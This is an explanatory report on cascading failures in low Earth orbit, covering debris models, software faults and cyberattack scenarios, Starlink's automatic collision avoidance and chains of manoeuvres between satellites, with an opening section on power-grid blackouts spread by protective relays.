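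The model then divides low Earth orbit into layers 10 km thick and calculates how often objects in each layer collide. It removes the objects that break up, adds their fragments and lowers the orbits of objects that cannot manoeuvre to account for drag. If at least one of two objects can still manoeuvre, the model cuts their collision risk by 99%. A comparison run starts from the same catalogue but leaves out the bomb. Neither run includes new launches.

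About 3 collisions occur in the first 15 days, with a 95% chance of at least one. The total reaches about 19 after a year, 20 after two years and 26 after a decade. The comparison run has about one collision in the first year and 12 over the decade.

Few of the 26 collisions could have been caused by fragments from earlier ones. About 19 are between two satellites, 5 are between a satellite and debris, and about 2 involve rocket stages. Even if such fragments had caused all 7 of the collisions involving debris or rocket stages, each collision would have led to only about 0.3 others within the decade. This is mostly a common-mode failure, in which the satellites lose control together and then hit one another.

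The danger falls after the first year because drag pulls disabled satellites out of orbit. About 5,600 are still in low Earth orbit after one year, 3,200 after two and 2,100 after ten. Newer Starlink satellites come down quickly because they have roughly ten times the surface area per kilogram that the model assumes for other satellites. Between the second and tenth years, about 6 collisions occur after the detonation, compared with about 10 in the comparison run, because the comparison run still has all its working satellites in orbit. At higher altitudes, disabled satellites and fragments stay in orbit and keep colliding.

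After ten years, the model has about 3,900 new fragments larger than 10 cm, compared with 2,650 in the comparison run. The difference of about 1,300 is less than half the number NASA found still in orbit nine years after China's 2007 anti-satellite test. By this measure, losing control of almost every satellite would do less lasting harm to the orbital environment than that one test, which took place at a higher altitude. The losses on the ground would be far worse, because nearly every service that depends on these satellites would stop.

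These reassuring results depend strongly on atmospheric drag, which increases when the Sun is active because the upper atmosphere expands. In one test, Petersen and colleagues kept the air as thin as it is in a quiet period for the whole decade, and the model produced 477 collisions instead of 26. They do not expect such conditions to last that long, but a failure at the start of a quiet period would still be more dangerous than one just before an active period. The ten-year total also varies between 16 and 88 depending on the choice of collision areas.

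The model leaves out impacts by debris smaller than 10 cm. Such impacts could disable many more satellites, though most would not create much new debris. Under the model's break-up rule, an object moving at 10 km per second needs a mass of about 0.46 kg to shatter a 575 kg Starlink satellite, but a lighter object can still end the satellite's mission.

The model may also overestimate collisions. Its comparison run produces about 1.2 a year under normal operations, but Forethought found records of only four confirmed collisions between catalogued objects in the history of spaceflight. These figures don't directly conflict, because the number of satellites has risen rapidly and some small impacts may have gone unnoticed. Still, the contrast between 19 collisions and one in the first year is probably more reliable than either number alone.

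### What carries over to a software fault

Satellites that cannot steer collide at the same rate whether radiation or a software fault disabled them. A permanent software failure across nearly all fleets would therefore cause much the same collisions, only slightly sooner. Software can fail everywhere within minutes, while radiation takes about a week to disable the satellites. With the clock at 4 days from the start, the expected number of collisions in the first 15 days would be 3.75 instead of about 3.

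In most other ways, a software fault should be less severe. It affects only satellites that run the faulty program, so other operators' satellites can still move out of the way. Disabled satellites may still report their positions, which makes them easier to avoid. Replacement satellites would not have to survive a radiation belt. Most importantly, engineers may be able to fix the fault.

If engineers restore control before the first collision, the satellites resume steering and no lasting damage has occurred. After a collision, restoring control no longer removes the danger, because operators cannot dodge fragments that nobody has located. According to Stuff, trackers typically need about 100 days to catalogue half of the debris from a collision, so even satellites with working thrusters could be exposed to unknown fragments for months.

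Petersen and colleagues assume that dead satellites tumble, which exposes more of their surface to the air. A software fault could be worse if it left satellites without thrusters but still able to control their orientation, because they might then fly edge-on and stay in orbit for longer. With the model's lowest drag values for Starlink satellites, the ten-year total rose from 26 to 35.

Lewis objects to the 2025 runaway calculation for altitudes of 520 to 1,000 km because many satellites there can dodge. A permanent loss of steering would also remove that objection. However, the threshold is the number of satellites that operators can *maintain* at a given altitude. If operators lost control and stopped launching replacements, drag would steadily reduce the number near 550 km, and that region could drop back below the threshold within years. The danger of a runaway would last much longer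 near 900 km.

### An estimate for partial failures

A fault that disabled only some satellites would be much less dangerous than one would expect from the share of satellites disabled. Serious collisions between two satellites mostly require both to be disabled, because a working satellite would avoid the other one. If the fault disables a random fraction *f* of satellites, the number of such pairs is proportional to *f*². Debris and old rocket stages never steer, so the number of collisions with them is proportional to *f*.

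The results of Petersen and colleagues allow a rough estimate, though it is not one of their findings. Their clock of 4 days with no steering at all amounts to 0.25 collisions a day. About 73% of the collisions in their ten-year total were between satellites. If the same division holds on the first day, the fault adds about

0.25 × (0.73 *f* ² + 0.27 *f*) collisions per day.

| Share of satellites disabled | Average wait for a collision | Chance within three days |
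|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 days | 53% |
| 50% | 13 days | 21% |
| 25% | 35 days | 8% |
| 10% | 117 days | 2.5% |
| 1.5% | about 950 days | 0.3% |

On these figures, a fault in a tenth of all satellites carries about a thirtieth of the collision risk of a fault in all of them. An operator that first sends new software to a small group of satellites would therefore reduce the risk more than in proportion to the group's size.

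The estimate probably overstates the danger of small failures. Just after the detonation, with 2.9% of satellites disabled, the model's clock was at about 250 days. Adding the estimate to the normal collision rate would give about 185 days. One reason for the difference is that the ten-year total includes collisions that would have happened anyway.

The estimate could greatly understate the danger if the fault is concentrated in one dense fleet. Starlink has about two-thirds of all active satellites, and many of them fly close together. In the June 2025 calculation by Thiele and colleagues, the chance of a collision within 24 hours was 17% overall and 15% for collisions involving a Starlink satellite. Other operators could still dodge and prevent some of those collisions, but a fault in Starlink's software alone could come close to the clock's worst case.

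### When there is too much to avoid

A fleet can also lose some of its ability to avoid collisions even when its software works correctly. Petersen and colleagues assume that every working satellite avoids 99% of potential collisions, however much debris there is, which they call optimistic for new or poorly tracked fragments. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026) instead treat avoidance as a limited resource in *Averting 'Gravity'*.

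In their model, each satellite has a fixed capacity for dealing with close approaches and divides it among all those in progress. Each approach has a deadline, and the satellite is destroyed if it has not dealt with the approach in time. The chance of failure is

α₀ + (1 − α₀) × *q* / (*q* + *Q*),

where α₀ is the chance when there is almost no debris, *q* is the number of fragments, and *Q* measures the satellite's capacity. If α₀ is 5%, the chance of failure rises to 52.5% once the number of fragments equals *Q*.

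Under some conditions, the same launch rate can lead to either of two stable outcomes. In one, there are few fragments and satellites avoid nearly all of them. In the other, there are so many fragments that avoidance often fails, and the resulting collisions keep the number high. The danger is a sudden jump from the first outcome to the second. Even then, the number of fragments stays finite, whereas in some simpler models it becomes infinite.

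Once the fragment count has jumped, launches have to fall well below the tipping point before the orbit recovers. In one example, with α₀ at 5%, operators would have to cut launches to 26% below the tipping point. More reliable avoidance, with α₀ at 0.5%, raises the tipping point by about a quarter but increases the necessary cut to 39%. If launches grow steadily past the tipping point, the fragment count stays low for a while before it jumps, so an orbit can look healthy when it is already overloaded.

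Gopalan and Honnappa focus mainly on launch rates, but the two stable states also matter for a software fault. A temporary fault could produce enough fragments to push an orbit into the bad state, and the orbit would stay there after the software was restored. Nobody knows whether any real orbit is close to entering that state. The model uses illustrative values, such as eight fragments per collision, and does not predict when a particular altitude would enter it.

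### The scenario of a cascade within three days

The Space Review's *Debris with telemetry* describes a hypothetical disaster that unfolds much faster. On a Tuesday in the late 2020s, 200 satellites from three megaconstellations, flying at about 550 km, stop obeying commands to manoeuvre, all in less than four minutes. An attacker has replaced the software that controls their thrusters, after stealing a contractor's password 13 weeks earlier. The satellites still send data and report their positions. The first collision happens within a day, and a cascade begins within three days.

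The article calls the scenario "not a forecast", but the attack is plausible. An attacker who wants to cause collisions only has to stop a satellite's owner from flying it, which is easier than taking over the flying. The timeline is much less plausible. The article attributes it to recent modelling work but does not name any.

Two hundred satellites are about 1.5% of those in orbit. On the estimate above, their failure would add about a one in 1,000 chance of a collision on the first day. The normal chance in the model by Petersen and colleagues is already about three in 1,000 per day. Even if all 200 were in Starlink's densest layer, two of them would collide roughly once every ten years according to the formula. The first warning in the scenario is for two satellites that will pass 412 metres apart. Among satellites that cannot steer, passes at least that close are about 1,700 times as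 common as passes within 10 metres.

The next step, in which a fragment from a collision hits another satellite, would also take longer than two days. In the model by Petersen and colleagues, the first few collisions leave about 800 fragments each that are larger than 10 cm. If all 800 fragments from one collision stayed in Starlink's densest layer, and none of the 3,600 satellites there could steer, a fragment would hit a satellite about once every three months. These hits would be rarer in reality, because many fragments would spread to other altitudes and most of the satellites in the scenario could still dodge. Smaller fragments would hit satellites more often, but few would shatter them.

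The Space Review describes the cascade as beginning when collisions outpace the natural decay of debris. That could briefly be true after any large collision, including the one in 2009, because hundreds of fragments appear at once. Kessler syndrome requires the imbalance to last, and a first collision barely changes the conditions that determine whether it does, such as the number of intact objects and how many of them can dodge. The article also cites altitudes of 800 to 1,000 km as evidence that the system is close to a cascade, but the satellites in its scenario are far lower, where drag is stronger.

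If nearly all satellites failed, the first collision would happen roughly as soon as the article suggests, but there would be no cascade within three days. In the model by Petersen and colleagues, the number of collisions per year is falling after ten years, although they think debris at high altitudes could grow without limit over centuries.

### What could disable so many satellites

In *Stuff*, the CRASH Clock's developers name a bad software update, a cyberattack and an exceptionally strong solar storm as possible triggers. None exactly matches the clock's assumption that every satellite loses control of both its path and its orientation.

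A bad software update could reach a whole fleet of satellites within minutes, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update reached computers around the world in 2024, but it would probably not affect fleets that run different software. Engineers can usually fix the problem if the satellites still accept commands. The worst kind of bad update would damage the program that receives the correction, since nobody can visit thousands of satellites to reinstall it.

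An attacker would try to prevent a repair. In the scenario from The Space Review, engineers try to restore the earlier software, but the satellites do not accept it. The February 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network is a partial precedent. It disabled large numbers of modems on the ground, but it did not affect the satellites' ability to steer and created no debris.

A solar storm affects every satellite operator at once. It heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites by amounts that are hard to predict. During the storm of May 2024, the strongest in decades, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days, mostly to maintain altitude, according to Thiele and colleagues. The unpredictable drag and the many simultaneous manoeuvres made it very difficult to work out which satellites might collide.

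Satellites in such a storm may still be able to steer, but operators no longer know reliably where to send them. Predicted positions can be wrong by several kilometres, while a dangerous pass is a matter of metres, so an avoidance manoeuvre could move a satellite towards an object instead of away from it. Each manoeuvre also makes other operators' predictions out of date. This couples the satellites through information, because one satellite's sensible manoeuvre makes decisions about the next satellite less reliable. Thiele and colleagues cite a study that found errors of up to 40 km in a satellite's estimated position immediately after it manoeuvred.

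No two satellites collided during the May 2024 storm, but this is weak evidence of safety. The clock was at about 6.8 days then, so even if no satellite had been able to manoeuvre for three days, there would have been a 64% chance of no collision. At the May 2026 value, the chance would be about 30%. The great storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense as the 2024 storm and came as two storms a few days apart.

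Current rules take little account of these triggers. Lewis points out that national regulators typically assess one satellite at a time and treat its risk of hitting a large object as zero while it can manoeuvre. Their assessments therefore don't cover a fault that disables a whole fleet. According to The Space Review, satellite licences also generally don't include a mandatory cybersecurity standard, although electricity and water companies in most developed countries have to meet one.

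The article's first recommendation is that satellites accept only software with a valid digital signature. This would not have stopped the attack in the article's scenario, because the operator's update system had signed the malicious software. A signature also gives no protection against an honest mistake, because it only verifies where an update came from. The article also proposes giving large satellites a second propulsion system with a separate command path and enabling them to avoid collisions without instructions from the ground. Both measures would help more than signatures. However, the second would move authority from people to software on the satellite, and if every satellite in a fleet ran the same avoidance program, one defect could affect them all.

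## Starlink's automatic collision avoidance

Starlink satellites run software that can change their orbits without an instruction from the ground. They made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a July 2026 report that SpaceX (2026) filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the constellation. That is about 1,140 manoeuvres a day.

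### From tracking data to a new path

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a paper by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA, SpaceX and a software company, explains how the system works.

1. Each satellite measures its own position by satellite navigation. SpaceX sends the US Space Force a prediction of where the satellite will go, including any manoeuvres it plans to make.
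2. Every eight hours, a Space Force squadron compares these predictions with its catalogue of other objects. It sends back a message about each predicted conjunction, with the positions of both objects and the uncertainty in each. The search covers a wide volume around each path, so the messages include objects that the satellite might meet if it changed course.
3. SpaceX uploads the messages to the satellite. About every ten minutes, the software on board recalculates the satellite's path for the next 48 hours and checks it against them.
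4. If the probability of a collision is above a set threshold, the software tries other paths until it finds one that is safe enough.
5. The satellite fires its thrusters, typically within five hours of the plan becoming final.
6. The satellite sends its new path to the ground, and SpaceX publishes it for other operators.

SpaceX has since added a faster source of tracking data. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, published in January 2026, the company now collects data from nearly 30,000 star trackers, the small cameras satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. These record about 30 million passing objects a day. SpaceX's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* says operators who submit a path usually get results in under a minute.

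The collision probability depends on the quality of the tracking as well as on the predicted distance. In a simplified form it is

*P* = (*R*² / 2*s*²) × e^(−*d*² / 2*s*²),

where *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, *d* is the predicted miss distance and *s* is the typical error in that prediction. The usual threshold for moving an uncrewed satellite is 1 in 10,000, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026). SpaceX's is 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower, and the company also applies separate criteria based on miss distance.

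Suppose *R* is 10 metres and *s* is 100 metres. An operator with the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 would move for any predicted miss below about 280 metres, and SpaceX for any below about 440 metres. If *s* is 1 km, the probability never reaches 1 in 10,000, even when the forecast is a direct hit, because the real positions are so uncertain. SpaceX would still move for any predicted miss below 3.2 km. Its low threshold therefore helps most when tracking is poor, but it also causes many unnecessary manoeuvres.

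*Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) points out that "collision-avoidance manoeuvre" is a slightly misleading name. The manoeuvre lowers the estimated probability of one particular collision but does not guarantee that the satellite will miss.

### People and AI in the system

People wrote the software and chose the threshold. They also negotiate with other operators, who can reach SpaceX's collision-avoidance staff at any hour. But they do not normally approve individual manoeuvres, which the system plans "without humans in the loop", according to Gopalan and Honnappa. This may have changed since 2019, when a SpaceX manager said that controllers on the ground double-checked the satellites' decisions, as reported in The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*.

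SpaceX gives crewed space stations extra protection. Its *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* describes planning satellite paths that stay far from the stations and having an operations team watch for conjunctions and respond to them.

At many other operators, an analyst makes the final decision on whether to go ahead. Computers do most of the screening and planning there too, according to *Collision avoidance*, a page from DLR, Germany's aerospace centre.

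"AI" is a doubtful description of Starlink's software. The steps Hejduk and colleagues describe use orbital mechanics, a probability calculation, a threshold and a search for a better path. None requires a model that learns from data, although SpaceX has not published its code and may use machine learning somewhere. Hejduk and colleagues think even "autonomous" can mislead. In their view, where the calculation happens, in orbit or on the ground, matters less than whether other operators can learn the result in time.

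Each satellite can shift only its own orbit, typically by less than a kilometre. But about 10,000 satellites run this kind of software, so the program as a whole has much more authority than any one copy.

### Why the number of manoeuvres has grown

Starlink made 2,219 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2021 and 49,384 in the six months to May 2024, according to figures collected by Lewis and Skelton in *Safety Considerations for Large Constellations of Satellites*. It made 148,696 in the six months to November 2025, and the latest figure is 39% higher.

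Manoeuvres have increased partly because there are more satellites and partly because the threshold is stricter. SpaceX used to move a satellite when the probability of a collision reached 1 in 100,000, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*. In the simplified formula, lowering the threshold to 3 in 10 million would by itself multiply the number of manoeuvres by 1.6 if the tracking error is 100 metres, and by 3.2 if it is 1 km. The number of manoeuvres is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous the orbits have become.

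A few badly placed objects don't explain it either. The ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often, five of them Chinese, account for 13,541 manoeuvres in the July 2026 filing, or 6.5% of the total. Bela reports in *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink* that seven Chinese objects accounted for 3,732 manoeuvres, or 2.5%, in the previous six months.

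### Lewis's argument about small risks

Hugh Lewis thinks a working Starlink satellite will eventually collide with something despite these manoeuvres. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), he says that each manoeuvre reduces the probability of a collision to about one in a million, "so small that it's negligible". Over a million manoeuvres, however, those small risks add up. He expects SpaceX to reach a million manoeuvres in total as early as June 2027, and possibly to make more than a million a year by 2030.

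If each of *n* manoeuvres leaves an independent collision probability *p*, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, this chance is 63% over a million manoeuvres and 19% over the 207,152 manoeuvres in the latest filing.

But one in a million cannot be the remaining risk after every manoeuvre, because Starlink's threshold for manoeuvring is lower, at 3 in 10 million. According to Lewis and Skelton, NASA recommends that a manoeuvre reduce the probability of collision by a factor of about 32. That would reduce the risk from a conjunction at Starlink's threshold to about 1 in 100 million. A conjunction would have to start at about 1 in 32,000 to end up at one in a million.

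| Risk left by each manoeuvre | Expected collisions per million manoeuvres | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Lewis's figure) | 1 | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million (no reduction from the threshold) | 0.3 | 26% |
| About 1 in 100 million (NASA's reduction from the threshold) | 0.01 | 1% |

The actual chance of a collision depends on how many conjunctions start far above the threshold. If 1% of a million manoeuvres began with a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 and the rest began at the threshold, NASA's reduction would leave about a 4% chance of at least one collision. The riskier 1% would account for more than three-quarters of that chance.

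Lewis and Skelton make the case another way, by multiplying the number of close passes in a year by their average collision probability. They include the many passes that are too unlikely to lead to a collision to trigger a manoeuvre. For Starlink in 2022, they start with 1.6 million close passes from public forecasts and an average probability of 3.1 in a million. They divide the number of passes by three because the public forecasts list too many, and the probability by about three to allow for manoeuvres.

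The adjusted average is almost exactly one in a million. Lewis's figure may come from this average, but the average covers all conjunctions and is not the risk left by a manoeuvre. These inputs give a 41% chance of a collision in 2022. Lewis and Skelton are more cautious, giving "more than a 10%" annual probability for some constellations. The inputs are probably too high for today's system, because the public forecasts give the maximum probability for each pass and SpaceX has since lowered its threshold.

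The company that runs the OneWeb constellation adds up its risks in much the same way. Its engineers Minguijon Pallas, Hervieu and Dominguez-Adame Palomo warn in *Space Traffic Management Performance for Large Constellations* (2025) that the total is useful for following trends but does not predict how many collisions will happen. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, told Pultarova that satellites are frequently "dodging ghosts" because the forecasts are so uncertain. Frequent false alarms alone do not show that the probabilities are wrong, because even an accurate warning of a 3 in 10 million chance of collision should almost always be a false alarm.

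Lewis is right that the operator of a large fleet cannot treat each small risk as zero, as regulators often do. The 63% figure is much less well supported. At the published threshold, the manoeuvres probably leave a collision risk of a few per cent per million performed. A million conjunctions that nobody acts on, with an average collision probability of 3 in 100 million, would add another 3%. Minguijon Pallas and colleagues also found that conjunctions that appear at the last minute make up a substantial part of OneWeb's total risk, and a lower threshold does not help if there is no time left to move.

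### Manoeuvres that lead to more manoeuvres

A successful manoeuvre can also require other satellites to move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, argued that Starlink satellites were setting off chains of manoeuvres among themselves. They used data from December 2022 to January 2024, when Starlink had at most about 5,200 active satellites and a higher threshold for manoeuvring, so their results describe an earlier version of the system.

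A satellite dodges an outside object by speeding up or slowing down slightly. This moves it closer to another satellite in its own constellation, which may then move as well, and so on. Chen and colleagues compare the effect to a traffic jam that forms without any obstacle because each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front.

Their model compares each satellite's change in speed with that of the satellite before it. If the ratio is below 1, the disturbance fades along the chain, and if it is above 1, the disturbance grows. The ratio depends on how strongly a satellite reacts to the distance from its neighbour (*a*₁), to its own speed (*a*₂) and to the difference between their speeds (*a*₃). For a constellation of any size, disturbances die out only if

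*a*₂² − *a*₃² − 2*a*₁ ≥ 0.

Chen and colleagues estimated these values from more than 14 billion records of Starlink positions. Most of the time *a*₁ was about 100 times *a*₂², so the left side was far below zero. The satellites reacted strongly to a shrinking gap, and little in their behaviour damped the reaction.

In June 2023 a NASA weather satellite, TROPICS-07, came close to a Starlink satellite, and Chen and colleagues traced a chain of 22 steps from that encounter. One piece of debris from Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test led to 27 further manoeuvres, and the longest chain in their data had 41. Such a chain could in theory go on indefinitely, but in practice it stops once the altitude changes add up to enough separation.

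Nobody outside SpaceX can see why a satellite moved, so Chen and colleagues had to infer the chains. They looked for a neighbour that had come closer to a manoeuvring satellite and later slowed down. Starlink satellites also make small manoeuvres to hold their positions, often daily according to Hejduk and colleagues, and some of these could be mistaken for links in a chain. If every neighbour had a 90% chance of making such a manoeuvre anyway, about one apparent chain in ten would reach 22 steps by coincidence.

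The model also assumes that each satellite responds only to the most threatening object. Hejduk and colleagues describe software that checks a new path against all the objects in its messages before using it. This should prevent many chains, but not all, because the software sometimes chooses a path that causes a problem more than 12 hours later. SpaceX accepts that the satellite will then have to manoeuvre again.

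The paper's headline figure of 81.4% is also unclear. In one place it is the share of manoeuvres between Starlink satellites that belonged to chains, and in another it is the share of all Starlink manoeuvres that did. If the second definition is correct, each manoeuvre to avoid an outside object led to an average of 4.4 more.

Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite take account of its neighbours both ahead and behind. A disturbance would then spread in both directions and fade, as it does along a row of springs with dampers. When they replayed a year of Starlink's encounters under this rule, extra manoeuvres fell by 80% on average. They also claim an eightfold increase in the network's lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. If chains caused 81.4% of all manoeuvres, eliminating every chain would make the supply of manoeuvres last only 5.4 times as long.

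The threat to the network's lifetime was probably small in any case. Chen and colleagues assume that a satellite has enough fuel for 350 avoidance manoeuvres. At the rate SpaceX reported for late 2023, about nine per satellite per year, the fuel would last 37 years, but Starlink satellites are designed to last only about five. At the 2026 rate of 46 a year for newer satellites, it would last between seven and eight years, so wasted manoeuvres matter more now.

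Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the chains since. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Starlink Constellation*, used public tracking data to detect satellite movements from August 2025 to January 2026. About 75% of these, or 197 a day, coincided with a predicted conjunction. Their method is too coarse to settle the question, and it probably missed most manoeuvres. They compare their count with about 275 manoeuvres a day for the whole constellation, but SpaceX's filing for June to November 2025 works out at about 810. However, they found that the regular pattern of satellites in Starlink's oldest layer hardly changed from day to day, which is evidence against chains badly disrupting it.

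Even if Chen and colleagues are right about every chain, the harm they found is wasted fuel, extra manoeuvres and interruptions to internet service. At each step in a chain, one satellite successfully avoids another, and none of the chains they describe ended in a collision.

### How two automatic systems could dodge into each other

Satellites with different operators can interact more dangerously. Suppose two satellites are about to pass with one 50 metres above the other. If the upper one climbs 300 metres, the gap grows to 350 metres. If the lower one also climbs 300 metres, the gap is 50 metres again, and both have used fuel for nothing. With slightly different manoeuvres, they could end up closer than before.

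Each operator could prevent this if it knew the other's plan, but plans can arrive too late. The Space Force compares paths every eight hours, but a Starlink satellite may carry out a manoeuvre within five hours of deciding on it. Hejduk and colleagues conclude that two fleets that both work this quickly cannot safely resolve a conjunction under the standard arrangements. They say a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision, but the comparison is poor because only one of those satellites could manoeuvre.

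The remedy is to agree in advance on who moves. Under its agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres. NASA announces its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the announced path. With some other operators, SpaceX divides the responsibility by time. The operator of a satellite passing through Starlink's altitudes has the first chance to move it, well before the conjunction. If the satellite does not move far enough, SpaceX takes over closer to the time.

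For fleets without a standing agreement, Hejduk and colleagues designed a shared service that compares new paths in under a minute. It lists each worrying conjunction, and either operator can claim or refuse responsibility for it. They considered having the service reject any new path that created a conjunction, but this would have put the burden on whichever operator submitted the next update. Operators could then have avoided work by updating less often, even though safety requires frequent updates.

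NASA has since tested this approach with Starling, a group of four small satellites that also manoeuvre automatically. The Starling side accepted responsibility for a conjunction with a Starlink satellite, and the software on the Starling satellite then planned and carried out the manoeuvre.

Starlink has a simpler default, which is that its satellite moves when a conjunction involves another operator's satellite. Apart from cases covered by agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest six months. This rule works well as long as only one large fleet follows it. If a second automatic fleet adopted the same rule, both satellites would move in every conjunction between the two fleets.

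China said that it moved its space station twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told *Astronomy* magazine that in one of those cases the Starlink satellite also appeared to have taken avoiding action.

### The near misses

The best-known early case had little to do with automatic avoidance. In late August 2019, US tracking data showed that ESA's wind-measuring satellite, Aeolus, would pass close to a Starlink satellite on 2 September. ESA (2019) says it contacted SpaceX on 28 August, and SpaceX replied within a day that it had no plan to act. The collision probability passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on the evening of 29 August and was around 1 in 1,000 by 1 September. On the morning of 2 September, ESA raised Aeolus by 350 metres, half an orbit before the closest approach.

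SpaceX said the probability was only 1 in 50,000 when it first decided not to move the satellite. A bug in its paging system then kept the on-call employee from seeing messages that the probability had risen. The two accounts mostly cover different days, so they conflict less than they seem to. Automatic avoidance was off because SpaceX was lowering the satellite to about 310 km for a test and used the software only in operational orbits.

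An alert to a person failed, so the case is better evidence for automation than against it. A firm answer was also valuable, because it let ESA move safely, knowing that the Starlink satellite would stay on its predicted path.

OneWeb and SpaceX, which operates Starlink, disagree about how serious an encounter between their satellites was in March 2021. OneWeb's satellites fly at about 1,200 km and have to climb through Starlink's altitudes after launch. OneWeb said that one of them had passed about 58 metres from a Starlink satellite, after a warning of a 1.3% chance of collision. It also said that SpaceX had switched off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance for a few hours so that OneWeb could steer around it safely. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no near miss and that the satellites would not have collided even without a manoeuvre.

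In December 2025, a satellite newly launched from China passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit. CAS Space, the Chinese company that launched the satellite, replied that the encounter took place almost 48 hours after its rocket released the satellite. If passes within 200 metres are random, about one in 400 will be within 10 metres.

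Both statements could be true, because tracking has a gap after every launch. SpaceX said in a July 2026 filing that collision checks for the launch itself end between a day and several weeks before the Space Force catalogues the new satellites and begins to screen them. During this gap, Starlink's automatic avoidance has no reliable predicted path for a new satellite unless that satellite's operator publishes one.

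SpaceX describes another close call from late 2025, without naming the other satellite. Until five hours before the closest approach, the two satellites were forecast to miss each other by about 9,000 metres. Then the other satellite manoeuvred unannounced, and the predicted miss shrank to about 60 metres. SpaceX's star trackers detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. The company says this might have failed if it had needed human approval. The only source is SpaceX, which was promoting its new tracking service at the time, but the timing shows why speed can matter.

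### The case for automation

Supporters of automatic avoidance argue that the busiest orbits would be unusable without it. The US Space Force was already sending about 600,000 conjunction messages a day in 2023. After filtering, an operator has about two alerts per satellite per week that need individual attention, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*. A fleet of 10,000 satellites would therefore have 20,000 alerts a week, and if each took ten minutes to review, SpaceX would need more than 80 full-time analysts.

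Delay is a stronger argument for automation than the number of alerts, which a company of SpaceX's size could hire people to handle. When ESA and SpaceX coordinated by email in 2019, the exchange took days, and ESA's head of space safety called the method "archaic". NASA's Starling team says that operators sometimes make unnecessary manoeuvres because they have to decide so early. A system that can wait until a few hours before the close approach has better forecasts and can ignore more false alarms.

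This argument mainly supports automatic action in the last few hours before a possible collision. When a forecast gives two days' notice, a person has time to check the plan. It is less certain that checking would help, since someone reviewing more than 1,000 manoeuvres a day would probably approve nearly all of them with little scrutiny.

Automation also lets SpaceX fly many satellites close together, which makes the orbits more dependent on the software to prevent collisions. The falling CRASH Clock is one measure of that dependence.

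### Traffic rules and much larger fleets

Space has no equivalent of air traffic control. *The Orbital Flash Crash*, by escv, notes that the United Nations guidelines for operators to share contact details and check for conjunctions are voluntary. According to Hejduk and colleagues, operators do not have to register with a screening authority, there is no standard level of risk at which they must act, and their computers have no common format for exchanging decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described progress towards a cooperative international system as comparatively stagnant.

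National licences fill part of the gap. SpaceX publishes its manoeuvre counts because of commitments in its FCC licences, and complains that few other operators have to do the same. It also says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their satellites' paths nor their contact details. SpaceX has a commercial interest in stricter rules for its rivals, but better data from all operators would make both its own system and theirs more reliable.

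The US Department of Commerce has been developing a civilian traffic coordination service and observed the preparations for the Starling test. SpaceX also runs a free screening platform. The platform is useful to other operators, but it means that the company with the most satellites also provides part of the system for coordinating with its satellites.

Proposed constellations would put far more strain on these arrangements. Plans for new constellations now total more than 1.8 million satellites, according to Lewis, and the FCC received applications for more than 1.2 million in 2026. SpaceX has applied for a third generation of Starlink with 100,000 satellites.

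The number of manoeuvres such a fleet would need depends heavily on what its satellites have to avoid, which applicants need not disclose. Starlink satellites currently make about 42 each per year. If that rate stayed the same, 100,000 satellites would make 4.2 million manoeuvres a year. If it rose in proportion to the size of the fleet, because most conjunctions were between the fleet's own satellites, each would make about 430 a year and the total would be 43 million. A satellite with fuel for 350 manoeuvres would then run out in less than ten months. The 43 million figure is probably far too high, since SpaceX arranges its own satellites to keep them apart.

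Sgobba wants regulators to ask for this number before granting a licence, along with evidence that the satellites carry enough fuel and automation to cope. SpaceX has also begun moving many of its satellites to lower orbits, where there is less debris and failed satellites fall out of orbit sooner.

Lewis would go further and give each constellation its own range of altitudes, so that large automatic fleets do not have to avoid each other. Current plans do not separate constellations this way. China's Thousand Sails constellation is likely to share some of Starlink's altitudes, and many of the proposed orbital data centres need the same few kinds of orbit. Separation would also favour whoever arrived first, as Lewis acknowledges, because a company that filled an altitude would in effect own it.

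## Power grid blackouts spread by automatic protection

Power grids have had real cascading failures, and investigators have timed the steps to a fraction of a second, whereas the evidence about chains of satellite collisions comes largely from models. The automated agents in grid failures are mostly protective relays. When the readings on a line or generator pass a set limit, its relay "trips" it, opening a circuit breaker that disconnects it from the grid. Each relay protects its own equipment regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid.

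### How one lost line can take down the others

When a line trips, customers keep using the same amount of electricity, so the power that line carried shifts immediately to the remaining lines. Suppose four identical lines supply a city, and relays disconnect any line carrying more than its rated 100 MW. If each line carries 70 MW and one trips, the other three carry about 93 MW each and stay connected. If each carries 80 MW, losing one raises the load on the other three to about 107 MW each, so they all disconnect and the city loses power.

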